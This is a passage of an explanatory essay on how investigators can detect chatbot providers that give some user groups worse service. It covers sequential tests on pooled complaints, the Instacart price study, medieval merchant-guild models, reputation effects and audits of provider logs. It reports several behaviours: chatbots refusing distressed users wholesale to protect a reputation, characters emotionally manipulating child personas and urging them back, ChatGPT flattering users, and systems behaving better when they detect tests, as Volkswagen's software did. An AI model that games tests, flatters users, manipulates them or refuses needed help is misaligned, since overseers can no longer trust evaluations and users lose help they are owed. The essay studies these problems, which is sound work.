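An investigator who doesn't know which group to suspect can test many. But if she tests 1,000 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, she will get about 50 false alarms even if the provider treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.005% risk of a false alarm, and the chance of even one among the thousand is at most 5%.

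The correction raises z₁ from 1.96 to about 4.06, and the number of conversations needed from each side rises from 3,800 to about 11,700. The investigator can therefore search 1,000 groups instead of one with about three times as many records per group. Searching a million groups would require only about 19,300 conversations from each side.

Small group sizes make detection harder than the number of groups does. In a pool of a million conversations, a group that makes up 0.1% of users supplies only about a thousand. Narrower group definitions, such as Welsh-speaking teenagers who use the service at night, are closer to how a provider might select people but leave fewer records to test.

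### Working from reports alone

Outsiders rarely get complete records, but they can more easily collect reports from people who think something went wrong. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such reports to find disproportionately harmed groups. A report here comes from someone who dealt with a particular system and believes it harmed her in a particular way. It includes characteristics such as her age and sex. She doesn't have to prove the harm, and people who had no trouble don't report.

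Without the satisfied users, the investigator can't calculate how often harm occurs. Instead, she compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population, meaning everyone who used the system and could have reported. If Welsh speakers are 1% of users but file 3% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of three. She chooses a factor β that she is willing to tolerate and tests, for each group, whether

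share of reports > β × share of the reference population.

Someone monitoring users' reports receives them one at a time and wants to raise the alarm as early as possible. But repeating an ordinary test after every report would make a false alarm increasingly likely. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which account for repeated checking.

Their sequential Z-test counts the reports from each group. It flags a group when its count after t reports exceeds

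tβμ + C√(2.07 t ln(K(2 + log₂ t)²/α)),

where μ is the group's share of the reference population, K is the number of groups and α is the permitted error. The first term is the largest number of reports the investigator would expect from a group she considers acceptable, and the second is a margin for luck. With C = ½, the error guarantee holds however few reports have arrived. A smaller C, equal to √(βμ(1 − βμ)), raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee is only an approximation that improves as reports accumulate.

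The other test imitates a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from a particular group. A report from the group multiplies her money by 1 + λ(1 − βμ), and any other report multiplies it by 1 − λβμ. The test adjusts λ, which sets the size of the bet, as reports come in. If the group's share of reports is no higher than βμ, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so her chance of ever reaching K/α dollars is at most α/K. The test flags the group if she reaches that amount, which is $290 for K = 29 groups and a permitted error of α = 10%.

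Both the betting test and the Z-test with C = ½ keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below α. If some group is overrepresented by more than β, both tests will eventually raise an alarm. Adding groups delays the alarm only slightly, because the number of groups, K, appears inside a logarithm. When two groups are equally overrepresented, the tests tend to flag the larger one first.

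Worse treatment of a small group can take a very long time to detect, though. Suppose the group that makes up 1% of users has bad outcomes in 3% of conversations instead of 2%, and all users are equally likely to report a bad outcome. With 1,000 candidate groups, β at 1.2 and a permitted error of 5%, the betting test would need about 30,000 reports on average, even with the best possible bets. If 1% of bad outcomes are reported, those reports would come from roughly 150 million conversations.

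### Vaccine reports and mortgage denials

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on a case with a known answer. Some Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers took myocarditis reports from the US government's vaccine database in the order they arrived, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would file false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports.

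The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. The Z-test flagged the young men after 69 reports, and its faster, approximate version flagged them after 34. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test found a harmed group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

Doctors had first noticed the myocarditis through individual cases, and later studies found that it mainly affected young men. The tests might have identified that group sooner, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Unlike a database of chatbot complaints, this database can also include patients who never complain, because manufacturers and health professionals have to report certain problems.

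The second experiment used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders. An earlier investigation had found racial disparities in loan approvals that the applicants' finances didn't explain. Dai and colleagues counted a denial as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would file a report after a denial. In one version, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances reported, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial category. In another, all rejected applicants reported, and in a third, those with the worst finances reported most.

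The table shows the betting test's averages over 100 simulations. Relative risk is the flagged group's true rate of harm divided by the average rate.

| Who reports | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly applicants with healthy finances** | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| **Everyone whose loan the lender denied** | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
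| **Mostly applicants with poor finances** | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that really were worse off, even when most reports came from people whose denial didn't count as harm. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed by a factor of 11 to 26. The method allows β to be raised later, so it makes sense to start with a low value.

The Z-test was faster but less reliable. At β = 1.6, when applicants with poor finances reported most, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. They suffered hardly more harm than average, though they may well have filed a disproportionate share of the reports.

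### When groups report at different rates

That failure has a general cause. A group's overrepresentation is the product of two ratios:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting,

where relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average for all users. The tests observe only the product. If an investigator is willing to assume that no group's relative reporting exceeds some number b, then a group flagged at β has a relative risk of at least β/b. Dai and colleagues give the example of b = 1.25 and β = 1.75, which implies that the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

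They also show how to estimate a group's absolute rate of harm. Let t be the rate at which harmed members report and f the rate at which unharmed members do, both relative to the average reporting rate of the whole population. If t is larger than f, then at least (β − f)/(t − f) of the group has been harmed. For example, if β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has been harmed. The reports don't include t and f, so an investigator has to estimate them another way, such as by surveying users.

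A group that reports harm more readily than others can trigger a false accusation. If its members suffer no more harm than average but report it twice as often, they file twice their share of reports, and any test with β below 2 will eventually flag the group. The error guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the group is overrepresented among the reports.

For selective exploitation, the opposite mistake, missing a group that is treated worse, is more serious. Suppose a group has bad outcomes 1.5 times as often as average but is half as likely to report each one. Its share of the reports is 0.75 times its share of users, so it looks better treated than everyone else, and collecting more reports only strengthens that false impression. A provider that selects people because they rarely complain would choose groups like this one.

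An outside investigator of a chatbot may not know each group's share of users, because usually only the provider has that data. The US government publishes vaccination figures, but Dai and colleagues still had to estimate the share of each combination of age and sex. If Welsh speakers are 1.5% of users but the investigator thinks they are 1%, a test with β set to 1.2 will eventually flag them even if the provider treats them well.

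Some of the same researchers later extended the idea to AI systems in general. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no public system for pooling reports about AI that is in mainstream use. They point out that social media played a similar role in April 2025, when so many people posted examples of ChatGPT flattering its users that OpenAI withdrew an update within about a week. But that problem affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts, and posts about a fault that affects a small group rarely spread like that.

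They also describe two successful pools from outside the chatbot industry. Mozilla used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect information on YouTube recommendations that people regretted seeing, and found that users who didn't speak English were the worst affected. FairFare pools the pay records of ride-share drivers, who have used the results to organise and influence legislation. In both cases, people already suspected a problem, and the pool gave them figures the companies couldn't dismiss as isolated complaints.

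### The same groceries at the same time

A study of Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, avoided the problem of unequal reporting by having every participant make the same request at the same time. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran the study with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, and published it as *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In five tests in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart baskets. Most did this during a video call, and one group met in a conference room. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing.

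The researchers could use the records of 193 of the 437 participants. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For these items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93.

Before publication, Instacart told the researchers that ten retailers were running short, randomised price tests, that most customers saw the standard price and that the tests used no personal data. The study had also found different prices at Target, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

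The report came out on December 9, 2025. On December 22, Instacart said it was ending all item price tests immediately and admitted that the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations. It repeated that the tests had never depended on personal data, demographics or shopping behaviour. Retailers and brands can still test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

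If Instacart's account is true, this was not selective exploitation. Customers expected one price for everyone, and the retailers and Instacart stood to gain from the tests, but the higher prices were assigned at random. The study gives this account some support, because the researchers compared prices by age, race, sex and income and found no meaningful differences.

That evidence is limited because 193 people across five stores are too few to rule out small differences between groups. The researchers also had no shopping histories for the three Safeway tests, so they couldn't check whether regular customers paid more there. In slides for a United Nations working group, also titled *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary describe using purchase history, income and household size. Instacart replied that the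 patents used deliberately broad language to keep its options open. A patent shows what a company has considered doing, so it is weak evidence of what the company actually does.

Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) reports that Instacart had also put a notice on some store pages, as New York law requires, saying that an algorithm set prices "using your personal data". The company said it used such data to calculate fees and offer incentives. A company's internal records can establish how it assigns people to prices, which pooled screenshots can't do. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the data and tools they use to set prices. The order is part of a general inquiry and doesn't accuse any of them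 of breaking the law.

The study also can't show which price was the normal one. At the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, so that may have been the standard price, with everyone else getting a discount. The researchers estimated that the differences could cost a family $1,200 a year, but a family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices, and the study recorded each shopper's prices just once.

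### Why identical requests beat complaints

Instacart's customers could have complained about the price tests only if they had happened to compare prices with someone else. The company's website told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Participants in the study didn't have to notice a difference. They all sent in screenshots, including those who got the lowest price, so the researchers knew how many of them had seen each price.

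Identical requests also rule out innocent explanations that ordinary records leave open. Suppose that 1% of short chatbot conversations and 5% of long ones go badly, whoever the user is. If a quarter of most people's conversations are long, 2% of their conversations go badly overall. For lonely users, half of whose conversations are long, the figure is 3%. The gap is the same as in the first example, even though the provider treats everyone alike. More records would only make the gap look more certain. An investigator can compare conversations of similar length, but she has to know that length matters, and the groups may differ in other ways she hasn't thought of.

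A simultaneous comparison also needs far fewer people. A price has no random error, so two screenshots showing different prices for the same item at the same moment are enough to show that customers aren't all getting the same offer. If a store charges a higher price to one customer in ten, 29 randomly chosen volunteers have a 95% chance of including both kinds of customer. If it charges the higher price to one in a hundred, the same chance requires about 300 volunteers. Showing who gets the higher price takes more volunteers, because the investigator has to compare groups.

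### When no two conversations are alike

Chatbots lack this advantage because their answers to the same question often differ by chance. Volunteers would have to ask many questions, and a grader would have to score the answers without knowing which group each came from. The investigator would then need the sample-size formula again.

She can choose the questions, though, and difficult ones with checkable answers make differences easier to see. If the model fails on 20% of such questions for ordinary users and 30% for the exploited group, about 290 answers from each group are enough to detect the difference. The first example had the same ratio between the two rates but required 3,800 conversations. This works only if the exploitation also affects the kind of question she can grade. Tax problems, for example, wouldn't reveal that a companion app makes lonely people feel guilty about logging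 off.

Some bad treatment also appears only after a long exchange. Two volunteers can send the same opening message, but if the chatbot answers them differently, their natural replies will differ too. They could follow a fixed script, but they would sound odd. Fresh accounts remove differences in history, but the provider may use that history to choose its victims. Using the volunteers' own accounts keeps whatever the provider has learned about them in the test, but their histories differ in many ways, so the investigator needs many people from each group.

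A provider that evades benchmarks could also easily spot hundreds of accounts sending the same question at the same moment, and give them all its best model. Volunteers could reword the questions and spread them over several days, but the requests would then be less comparable, and a model update in the meantime could explain a difference. Random timing would at least expose each group to updates equally. Users' own AI agents could automate such comparisons. A pool of real conversations would be harder for the provider to recognise as a test, but users would give up some privacy.

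Recruitment is still a problem with any of these methods. The Instacart volunteers came mainly from Consumer Reports members and More Perfect Union's audience, and they could handle a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at the same time. Such people are probably among the last a provider would choose to exploit. An investigator who wants to protect quiet users has to recruit some of them, perhaps through a library or a relative, without changing how they normally use the service.

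## Why shared information also needs a shared response

Suppose an investigator has pooled enough records to prove that a provider gives one group of users worse answers. If only those users then leave, the reputational loss λ stays small, and exploitation may still benefit the provider even though everyone knows about it. Medieval merchants faced a similar problem with the rulers of foreign trading towns, and economists have modelled how they dealt with it.

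### A ruler who cheats a few traders

In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) ask how merchants could trust a ruler to protect them and their goods. The ruler taxed their trade, but once they had arrived he could save the cost of protecting them or let his subjects rob them. He could also do this to only some merchants. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model in full.

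Let f(x) be the total value of trade when x merchants come each year. It rises with x up to a peak at x*, the efficient volume of trade. The ruler collects a tax of τ on each unit of trade and spends c of it on protection, so he earns (τ − c)f(x) a year. If each merchant knows only how the ruler treated him personally, the ruler's net gain from cheating a small share of them is proportional to

cf(x*) − [δ/(1 − δ)] × (τ − c) × x*f′(x*).

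The first term is what the ruler saves now by cheating, and the second is the future profit he loses when his victims stay away. Trade is at its peak, so f′(x*), the value that one more merchant adds to total trade, is zero. The second term is therefore also zero, and the ruler gains by cheating a few merchants however patient he is.

For example, suppose 10,000 merchants bring trade worth a million coins a year, the tax is 10%, protection costs 5% and δ is 0.9. Suppose total trade falls by the square of the share of merchants who stay away, so losing 1% of them reduces trade by only 0.01%. The ruler saves five coins by leaving one merchant unprotected. If that merchant never returns, the ruler loses less than a hundredth of a coin in future profit.

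Word of mouth doesn't solve the problem. If ten merchants stay away for each one cheated, the cheater loses about half a coin and still comes out ahead. In the model, each merchant is infinitely small, so cheating a few is profitable however many stay away for each one cheated. With 10,000 merchants, at least 34 would have to stay away for each victim to make cheating one unprofitable.

The result changes if a guild can tell all the merchants to stay away. The ruler then risks the profit he makes from the average merchant, which is much larger than what he makes from the last one to arrive. If the chance that the guild discovers the cheating is at least as high as the share of merchants he cheats, honest trade can continue as long as

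c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (τ − c).

In the example, cheating one merchant still saves five coins, but it carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 450,000 coins in future profit, an expected loss of 45 coins.

### Merchants who break the boycott

An announcement may not be enough, because a boycott makes it attractive to be one of the few who still trade. When few merchants come, each is valuable to the ruler, so they have good reason to trust him to treat them well. In the example, he could credibly promise protection to up to 94% of the usual number. If that many came, total trade would fall by only about a third of a percent, and the expected cost of cheating one merchant would drop from 45 coins to less than a fifth of a coin.

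Guilds therefore needed power over their own members. Many had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a merchant who ignored a boycott could lose his share of those rights. In 1284, German towns stopped selling food to Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship. The towns posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of the German trading associations abroad. In 1358, the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, boycotted Bruges and threatened anyone who broke ranks with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the boycott, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms two years later.

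Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute the view that guilds had to punish their own members, arguing that the power to restrict membership was enough. Chatbot users have neither power, since anyone can open an account and nobody can punish a user for keeping one.

### How far the comparison goes

In an AI service, the provider corresponds to the ruler, good answers to the protection, and subscription fees to the tax. Users who see only their own chats are like merchants who know only how the ruler treated them themselves. A pool that publishes its findings is like a guild that can announce a boycott but can't enforce it.

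The comparison is weaker on the value of a single user. The last merchant adds nothing for the ruler because he competes with the others for the same trade, but software users rarely get in each other's way, so a subscriber who pays more than she costs to serve is worth keeping. The ruler's calculation fits better for free users, heavy users on a flat fee, and busy hours, when computing power is short and each user slows down the rest.

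Leaving can also be harder for a user than for a merchant. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on Jewish merchants from 5% to 10%. The merchants sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the increase. A chatbot user who leaves may lose saved conversations and have to change how she works. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* points out that ChatGPT has become part of how millions of people work and think. The harder it is to leave, the more mistreatment a user will put up with, even when she knows about it.

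She also needs a better provider to switch to. If users have only a few good providers to choose from and suspect them all of the same practice, boycotting one makes little sense. A rival that credibly treats everyone well makes a boycott easier, and it has a commercial reason to publicise the scandal.

Some users may even gain from the exploitation of others. A provider that saves money on its Welsh answers may spend some of it on faster service for English speakers. In the guild model, cheating some merchants makes the others safer, because the ruler has fewer merchants left and values each of them more. A boycott may therefore need support from the people with the least reason to join it.

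The closest thing to a guild may be an employer, a university or a government department that buys accounts for thousands of people. It can cancel them all with one decision, even if individual users would rather keep theirs. But if its own staff are getting excellent service, it has little reason to act on behalf of lonely teenagers on free accounts.

Large numbers of users can act together without any enforcement, as a boycott of ChatGPT showed in early 2026. OpenAI had agreed to provide AI for classified US military networks, a deal its rival Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on February 28. Claude then passed ChatGPT in the App Store, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reports. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures,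 according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

A large percentage rise in uninstalls can still involve few people. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a rise of 295% means about four in a thousand. The cause was also unusually easy to rally around. Everybody could read about the contract, users didn't have to work out whether they were victims, and the campaigners could recommend other services. A statistical finding that Welsh speakers get slightly worse answers has only the last of these advantages.

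So pooling evidence deters exploitation only if it also leads people who aren't victims to respond. They are most likely to do so when they fear being next and can switch easily.

### Asking a record-keeper

Traders can also protect themselves without organising a boycott or watching each other. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model a market in which no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can see how a partner treated others. An honest deal earns each side 1, but a trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, more than 1, so everyone cheats if nothing else is in place.

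The researchers then add a judge who keeps records, called the law merchant after the medieval commercial code. Each deal now goes through these steps:

1. Each trader pays Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, and each learns whether the other cheated.
3. A victim can complain at a cost of C, but only if he asked about his partner beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards him damages of J.
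5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge records any refusal, and future partners who ask about the cheat will not deal with him.

Let f(J) now stand for what it costs the cheat to pay damages of J, including anything lost in the transfer. The system keeps traders honest if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The left side is the value to the cheat of future honest trade, which must exceed what he would save by refusing to pay. The damages must also cancel the gain from cheating and be large enough to make complaining worthwhile. With δ at 0.9, the system can still work even when cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, a query costs a third of the profit on an honest deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of every payment is wasted.

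Each trader helps the others for selfish reasons. He asks about his partner because otherwise he couldn't complain later, and he complains because he wants the damages. When the system works, nobody cheats, so the only cost is Q.

For AI services, a public registry could list unpaid awards against each provider, and users could check it before subscribing. They might not even need to check if an app store removed providers with unpaid awards. The organisers of the Champagne fairs, major trade fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, similarly controlled who could enter, so a merchant could assume that anyone he met there was in good standing.

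But the model assumes that victims know when someone has cheated them and that the judge always finds the truth. With a chatbot, the registry would have to accept claims from a pool on behalf of people who never noticed they had been cheated.

Traders in the model avoid a known cheat because they expect him to cheat them too. When exploitation is selective, an English speaker who reads about an unpaid award to Welsh speakers doesn't expect the same treatment. If only Welsh speakers avoid the provider, it may prefer losing them to paying the award. A gatekeeper such as an app store could solve this by excluding the provider for all users, much as a guild enforced a boycott.

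The record-keeper may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that a judge who demands bribes from honest traders by threatening to damage their records can lose more in fees than he gains in bribes, because his victims stop using him. They expect it to be harder to stop him from taking bribes from cheats to hide judgments against them. A registry funded by fees from the providers it lists would face the same temptation.

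The history behind the model is also disputed. An article on Naked Capitalism (2015), citing Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) among others, says that the Champagne fairs had no private judges and that public courts settled disputes there. The model's logic doesn't depend on this, but if the article is right, the fairs are poor evidence that a registry of AI providers could work without courts to back it.

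### Users outside the pool

A strong organisation may protect its members while the provider keeps exploiting everyone else. In 1280, most foreign merchants in Bruges, including Germans, Italians and Spaniards, moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg because Bruges kept breaking its promises. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans, whose association couldn't control German merchants outside the city. It respected the Germans' rights only after they held their own boycott from 1307 to 1309, by which time their towns had learned to act together.

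A chatbot provider could do the same. Suppose it is short of computing power at peak hours and secretly sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper, worse model. Half of its users then join a pool, and the provider can tell which ones. If it stops downgrading the pool's requests and downgrades 20% of everyone else's instead, the overall rate is still 10%, but the pool's members will find no downgrades in their shared data.

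A pool can also make it profitable to exploit outsiders when it wasn't before. In the earlier example of a talkative and a quiet group, the quiet users were safe only because the provider mistook some talkative users for quiet ones. If all the talkative users join a pool and the provider can see who has joined, it no longer makes that mistake, and exploiting the remaining users becomes profitable.

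Pooling therefore shifts exploitation onto users outside the pool when the provider can recognise members and either has a fixed amount of bad service to give or can use membership to tell which users are unlikely to report. Otherwise, a pool that covers half the users may protect that half and leave the rest no worse off. Keeping membership secret would help, as would drawing members at random from all users.

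Members may not object to a pool that protects only them. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the Hansa secured its own merchants' rights and then used its power to crush rival groups of traders. A powerful users' organisation might similarly bargain for better service for its members, with little concern for whether other users get worse service as a result.

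### When a clean record makes service worse

Pooled records can also harm the people they are meant to protect if they show what an expert did but not whether it was right. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built a model in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of the expert's service. Wolitzky (2024) gives a short version of the model in *Reputation in Markets*.

A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair, -2 from the wrong one, and 0 if she stays away. The model works for any values as long as the loss is larger than the gain. A good mechanic wants exactly what his customers want, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs he did but not what the cars needed.

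If customers knew the mechanic was good, they would all hire him and get the right repair. Suppose instead they think there is a 1% chance he is bad. A bad mechanic replaces twice as many engines as an honest one, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. After eight replacements in a row, customers put the chance at 72%, and none of them will hire him again.

Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car really needs a new one. If he replaces it, he gets 1 now and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he gets −2 now but proves that he isn't bad. If customers always hire a mechanic who has proved this, he then gets 1 from every later customer, so he prefers the tune-up whenever δ is above ¾. A good mechanic would therefore do a tune-up whatever the eighth car needs. The eighth customer knows this and stays away. That means a seventh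 replacement would already end his career, so the seventh customer stays away too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. If customers don't always hire a proven mechanic, they may sometimes hire him before he has proved himself, but the good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches one.

Suppose people who seem distressed ask a chatbot how much of a sleeping pill is safe. Half of them need a plain answer, and the other half need a refusal and a helpline number. A pool publishes how often each chatbot gives distressed users dosage information, but not what each user needed. A reckless provider answers everyone, so each plain answer a careful provider gives makes it look more reckless. To avoid this, the careful provider may tell its chatbot to refuse them all. The users who needed a plain answer then get worse help than before, and people who expect a refusal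 stop asking.

If the provider still advertised help for people in distress, the refusals could count as selective exploitation, because the provider would gain a cleaner reputation. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude refused some requests from less educated foreign users, but this isn't evidence of such exploitation, because nothing suggests that the refusals were meant to protect Claude's reputation.

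Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) worked out the conditions this effect depends on in *When is Reputation Bad?* Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the expert could do to attract them must risk making him look bad. The effect would disappear if customers could see exactly how he responds to each kind of problem. Learning how the repairs turned out doesn't remove it unless that information is perfectly accurate.

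Strong prior trust also helps. With the payoffs above, customers hire the mechanic regardless if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that he always does the right repair, whatever it does to his reputation. An expert can also prove himself by giving a gift so large that a bad expert would never give it. A chatbot provider might prove itself by paying for a human adviser to call the user, if users could be sure that a reckless provider wouldn't pay for this.

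Limiting how far back records go doesn't help much. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that when customers see only a fixed number of recent periods, a long record still ruins the market, and a short one avoids this only because it contains too little information to change their decisions. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when customers also care about the long run, as a corporate client might. But this may not hold if customers' doubt is about the expert's competence. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) presents a model in which a recommender's concern for reputation can shut down the market even with a single long-lived customer.

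Real customers react to this kind of record. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection station that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Demand also depended on a station's failure rate across all its customers. Inspectors could therefore lose business by honestly failing a dirty car, which pressured them to pass too many cars. A pool that rated chatbots by user satisfaction might similarly reward flattery, while one that counted risky answers would reward refusals.

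Pooling worsens service when a provider can improve its record by giving users the wrong answer. To avoid this, the pool has to include wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, so someone has to judge what each user needed. That judgment requires much more of the conversation than a complaint or rating contains.

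## Auditing the provider's own logs

The provider has every conversation in full, including those of people who never noticed anything wrong. An auditor who can read a random sample of these logs doesn't have to wait for complaints, and a few thousand conversations are often enough.

### How many conversations an auditor has to read

If a share p of all conversations is exploitative, a random sample of n conversations contains at least one with probability

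1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the share of conversations that are exploitative, is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. These chances are nearly the same whether the service has ten million conversations or ten billion.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every exploitative conversation she reads. This is realistic when a companion app makes a user feel guilty about logging off, but a mediocre answer in Welsh looks like an ordinary mistake. If she recognises only one case in five, she needs five times as many conversations. The table gives the approximate sample she needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

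| Share of conversations that are exploitative | Auditor recognises every case | Auditor recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 300 | 1,500 |
| **0.1%** | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| **0.01%** | 30,000 | 150,000 |

Much smaller samples can still deter a provider. In the earlier example, a provider doubles its profit on 1% of its users, with δ at 0.99. Suppose the scheme affects one in ten of that group's conversations, or 0.1% of all conversations, and one proven case is enough for a scandal. Even if the scandal would drive away only the exploited group, the scheme stops paying once an auditor reads eleven random conversations a month. If everyone would leave, about one conversation every ten months is enough.

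An auditor who already suspects a particular group can check that group's conversations first. In this example, checking 29 of them gives her the same 95% chance as checking 3,000 from the whole service.

When she can't recognise bad treatment in a single conversation, she has to compare groups, as with pooled records. The logs make this easier because she can draw as many conversations from the group as she needs, rather than hoping a random sample contains enough. If the provider cooperates, she can also take a real question from the group, remove whatever reveals who asked it, and put it to the same model under the same instructions. If the answers are consistently better without those details, the group's questions can't be the reason it got worse answers.

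### Counting people in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gives estimates that could only have been made with access to OpenAI's logs. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

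A survey of 1,000 users would probably include only one or two people from the first group, and they might not mention it. But OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would add 0.1 percentage points to the result, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania.

The estimates also describe the users rather than how ChatGPT treated them. The same logs could show what share of suicidal users got a safe answer, and whether that share was lower in long conversations or on free accounts. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figures unless an auditor could check them.

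### Posing as a child

Outsiders can audit a chatbot without the company's help by opening accounts and posing as different kinds of user. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers spent about 50 hours talking to characters on Character.AI while posing as five children aged 12 to 15. They held a 15-minute conversation with each of 50 characters and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. They then talked longer with the 26 characters that made suggestions and asked questions of their own.

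The researchers counted 669 harmful replies, or about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation. Some characters claimed to have felt abandoned while the child was away. When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to return.

*Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) credits this test to the office of New York's attorney general. That is probably a mistake, because the number of harmful replies, the hours and the children's ages all match ParentsTogether Action's test. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that state attorneys general summarised outside groups' research in an October 2026 court filing, which may explain the confusion.

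The test is good evidence of what the characters would do to accounts registered to children. It doesn't show how often real children had such conversations, since the researchers chose the characters and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. They also had no adult accounts, so they couldn't show that the characters treated children worse than adults. Matched adult personas would allow that comparison, but only the logs could show how common the problem was.

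In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, attorneys general wrote that harmful conversations with children were "more widespread" than they had imagined. Their examples came from parents who had spoken publicly, and such examples can't show what share of children is affected.

### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Another weakness of test accounts is that a system may detect them and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, then ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount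 of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had software that lowered their emissions during tests. The investigation began after engineers from West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI service could likewise behave better in conversations that look like tests.

Real logs show how the provider treated users in ordinary use. The conversations took place before the auditor chose them, so the provider couldn't have improved its service in those conversations to impress her.

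### Summaries in place of transcripts

Many users would object to an auditor reading their conversations. Anthropic tried to avoid this with Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and staff normally see only summaries of many conversations at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
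2. The system groups conversations with similar topics into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster.
5. A further check removes summaries that still contain private information.

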